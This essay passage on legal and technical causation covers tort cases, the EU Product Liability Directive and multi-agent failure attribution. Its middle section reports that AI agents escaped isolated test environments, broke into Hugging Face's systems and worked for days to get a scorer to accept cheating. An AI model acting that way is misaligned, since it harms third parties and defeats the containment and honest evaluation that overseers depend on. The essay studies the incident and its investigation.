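Courts regularly decide causal disputes without an agreed set of variables. In negligence cases, they usually start with the but-for test and ask what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. The law sets that comparison, so the court doesn't have to consider everything else the defendant might have done. In McDonald's terms, the law supplies part of the modal profile.

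Courts also have rules for cases in which nobody can establish what happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one of them could prove that he wasn't responsible.

Passing the but-for test is not enough for liability, since almost any event has countless but-for causes. The defendant's conduct must also be the legal or proximate cause, which in many courts depends on whether the harm was of a foreseeable kind. In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the company operating the ship wasn't liable, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the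 oil would burn. Five years later, the owners of two other ships brought a claim about the same fire, and the Privy Council held the company liable because a competent engineer would have seen a small but real risk.

The spill was a but-for cause of the damage in both cases, but the parties put different possibilities before the court. The wharf's owner had reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because its own men had kept welding above the oil. So a court can be neutral and still reach a verdict that depends on what the parties wanted it to consider.

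### Presumptions of causation in the new EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products covers software, including AI systems. Suppose that an AI assistant deletes a family's photographs. Lost data counts as damage under the Directive unless people use the data professionally. The family has to prove that the assistant was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But a court must presume the causal link in either of these situations:

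- the family has shown that the assistant was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect;
- the family faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, for instance because the technology is so complex, and shows that the link is likely.

The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that a scheduled job would have emptied the folder that night anyway. The court would then have to decide whether losing the photographs for the rest of the day counts, because the presumptions don't choose the variables. They do determine who loses if neither side can establish a model, and they put pressure on the manufacturer, which knows most about the system, to produce one. The word "kind" also leaves room for argument. Missing files are typical of an assistant that deletes too freely, but the early loss of files already due for deletion might not be.

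As of October 2026, the Directive doesn't yet apply. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it will cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reported in June that many states were behind. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that states can't depart from the common rules, and that a substantial update after the deadline may bring an older product under them. Companies update AI systems often, so systems already on the market may soon come under the new rules.

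### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the incident. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research published a joint report the same day.

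OpenAI names several causes. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says that a highly capable internal research model was the main driver and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May and considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. In the technical report, OpenAI also says that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Its remedies cover infrastructure, monitoring, training and incident response, so it evidently thinks that a change in any of these areas could help prevent another breach.

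The joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that it was less likely that they were trying to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

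These accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. OpenAI explains why the agents weren't contained, and the joint report explains why they attacked this target. A causal model built to answer one question would leave out variables that matter to the other.

The scope of an inquiry also limits which causes it can find. Greenblatt says that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's copy of the report lists 26 June to 13 July as in scope. Neither period includes May. An inquiry confined to those weeks could describe the agents' reasoning but couldn't establish what in their training had produced it. OpenAI disclosed the earlier history in its own report, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), also shows that the company failed to act on several warnings. But the investigators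 worked at OpenAI for only six days in total. A reader's comment on the joint report objected to the terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for a fuller inquiry in which outside researchers could run the models, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These experiments are interventions in the sense used in causal models, and they could show whether a suspected cause in training made a difference, but somebody would still have to decide which parts of the data to remove.

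It is harder to say which agents caused the breach. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. If the attack would have gone ahead after removing any one of them, no single agent's participation was a but-for cause. If the causal model has a variable for each agent, Halpern's definition might count many of them as parts of a large joint cause. If it instead has a single variable for which AI model the agents ran on, that AI model might be a but-for cause by itself. OpenAI's statement uses something like the second description, which suits a company that can retrain an AI model but has no reason to blame one copy of it.

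### Which agent caused the failure

Developers of multi-agent AI systems often need to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems, one built by hand and the rest generated by an algorithm. Each annotation names the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

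They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The correction leaves the earlier steps the same and changes the later ones "to ensure correctness". If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts. This looks like the but-for test, but an ordinary intervention would replace only one step and let the other agents respond as they normally do. Suppose that one agent makes a harmless slip at step 3 and another makes a fatal mistake at step 7. If correcting step 3 also makes every later step correct, the task succeeds, so the harmless slip is the earliest decisive error. Human annotators would probably ignore the slip, but they would then be using their own judgment about causes instead of the definition.

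Three experts divided the failures among themselves and labeled them, each marking between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and checked one another's work. Zhang and colleagues chart how often the experts disagreed when they voted on the uncertain cases, and say that judgments of how serious a mistake is can be subjective. Since the experts didn't all label every failure independently, we can't tell from the study how often they would have agreed overall.

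Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, in per cent, when the model also had the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
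|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent but was worse than guessing for finding the step in the generated systems. On the hand-built system, combining the whole-log and step-by-step methods raised accuracy on the step to 12.3%. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently beat GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and other researchers have since proposed new methods, such as RAFFLES (2025). The scores therefore probably understate what is possible now, though better models won't remove the uncertainty in the labels.

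The methods did better at identifying which agent most often made the decisive error. When Zhang and colleagues counted the errors across all the hand-built system's failures, every method correctly picked the agent that operates the web browser. This is enough for a developer to know which agent to improve, even if the verdicts on individual failures are often wrong.
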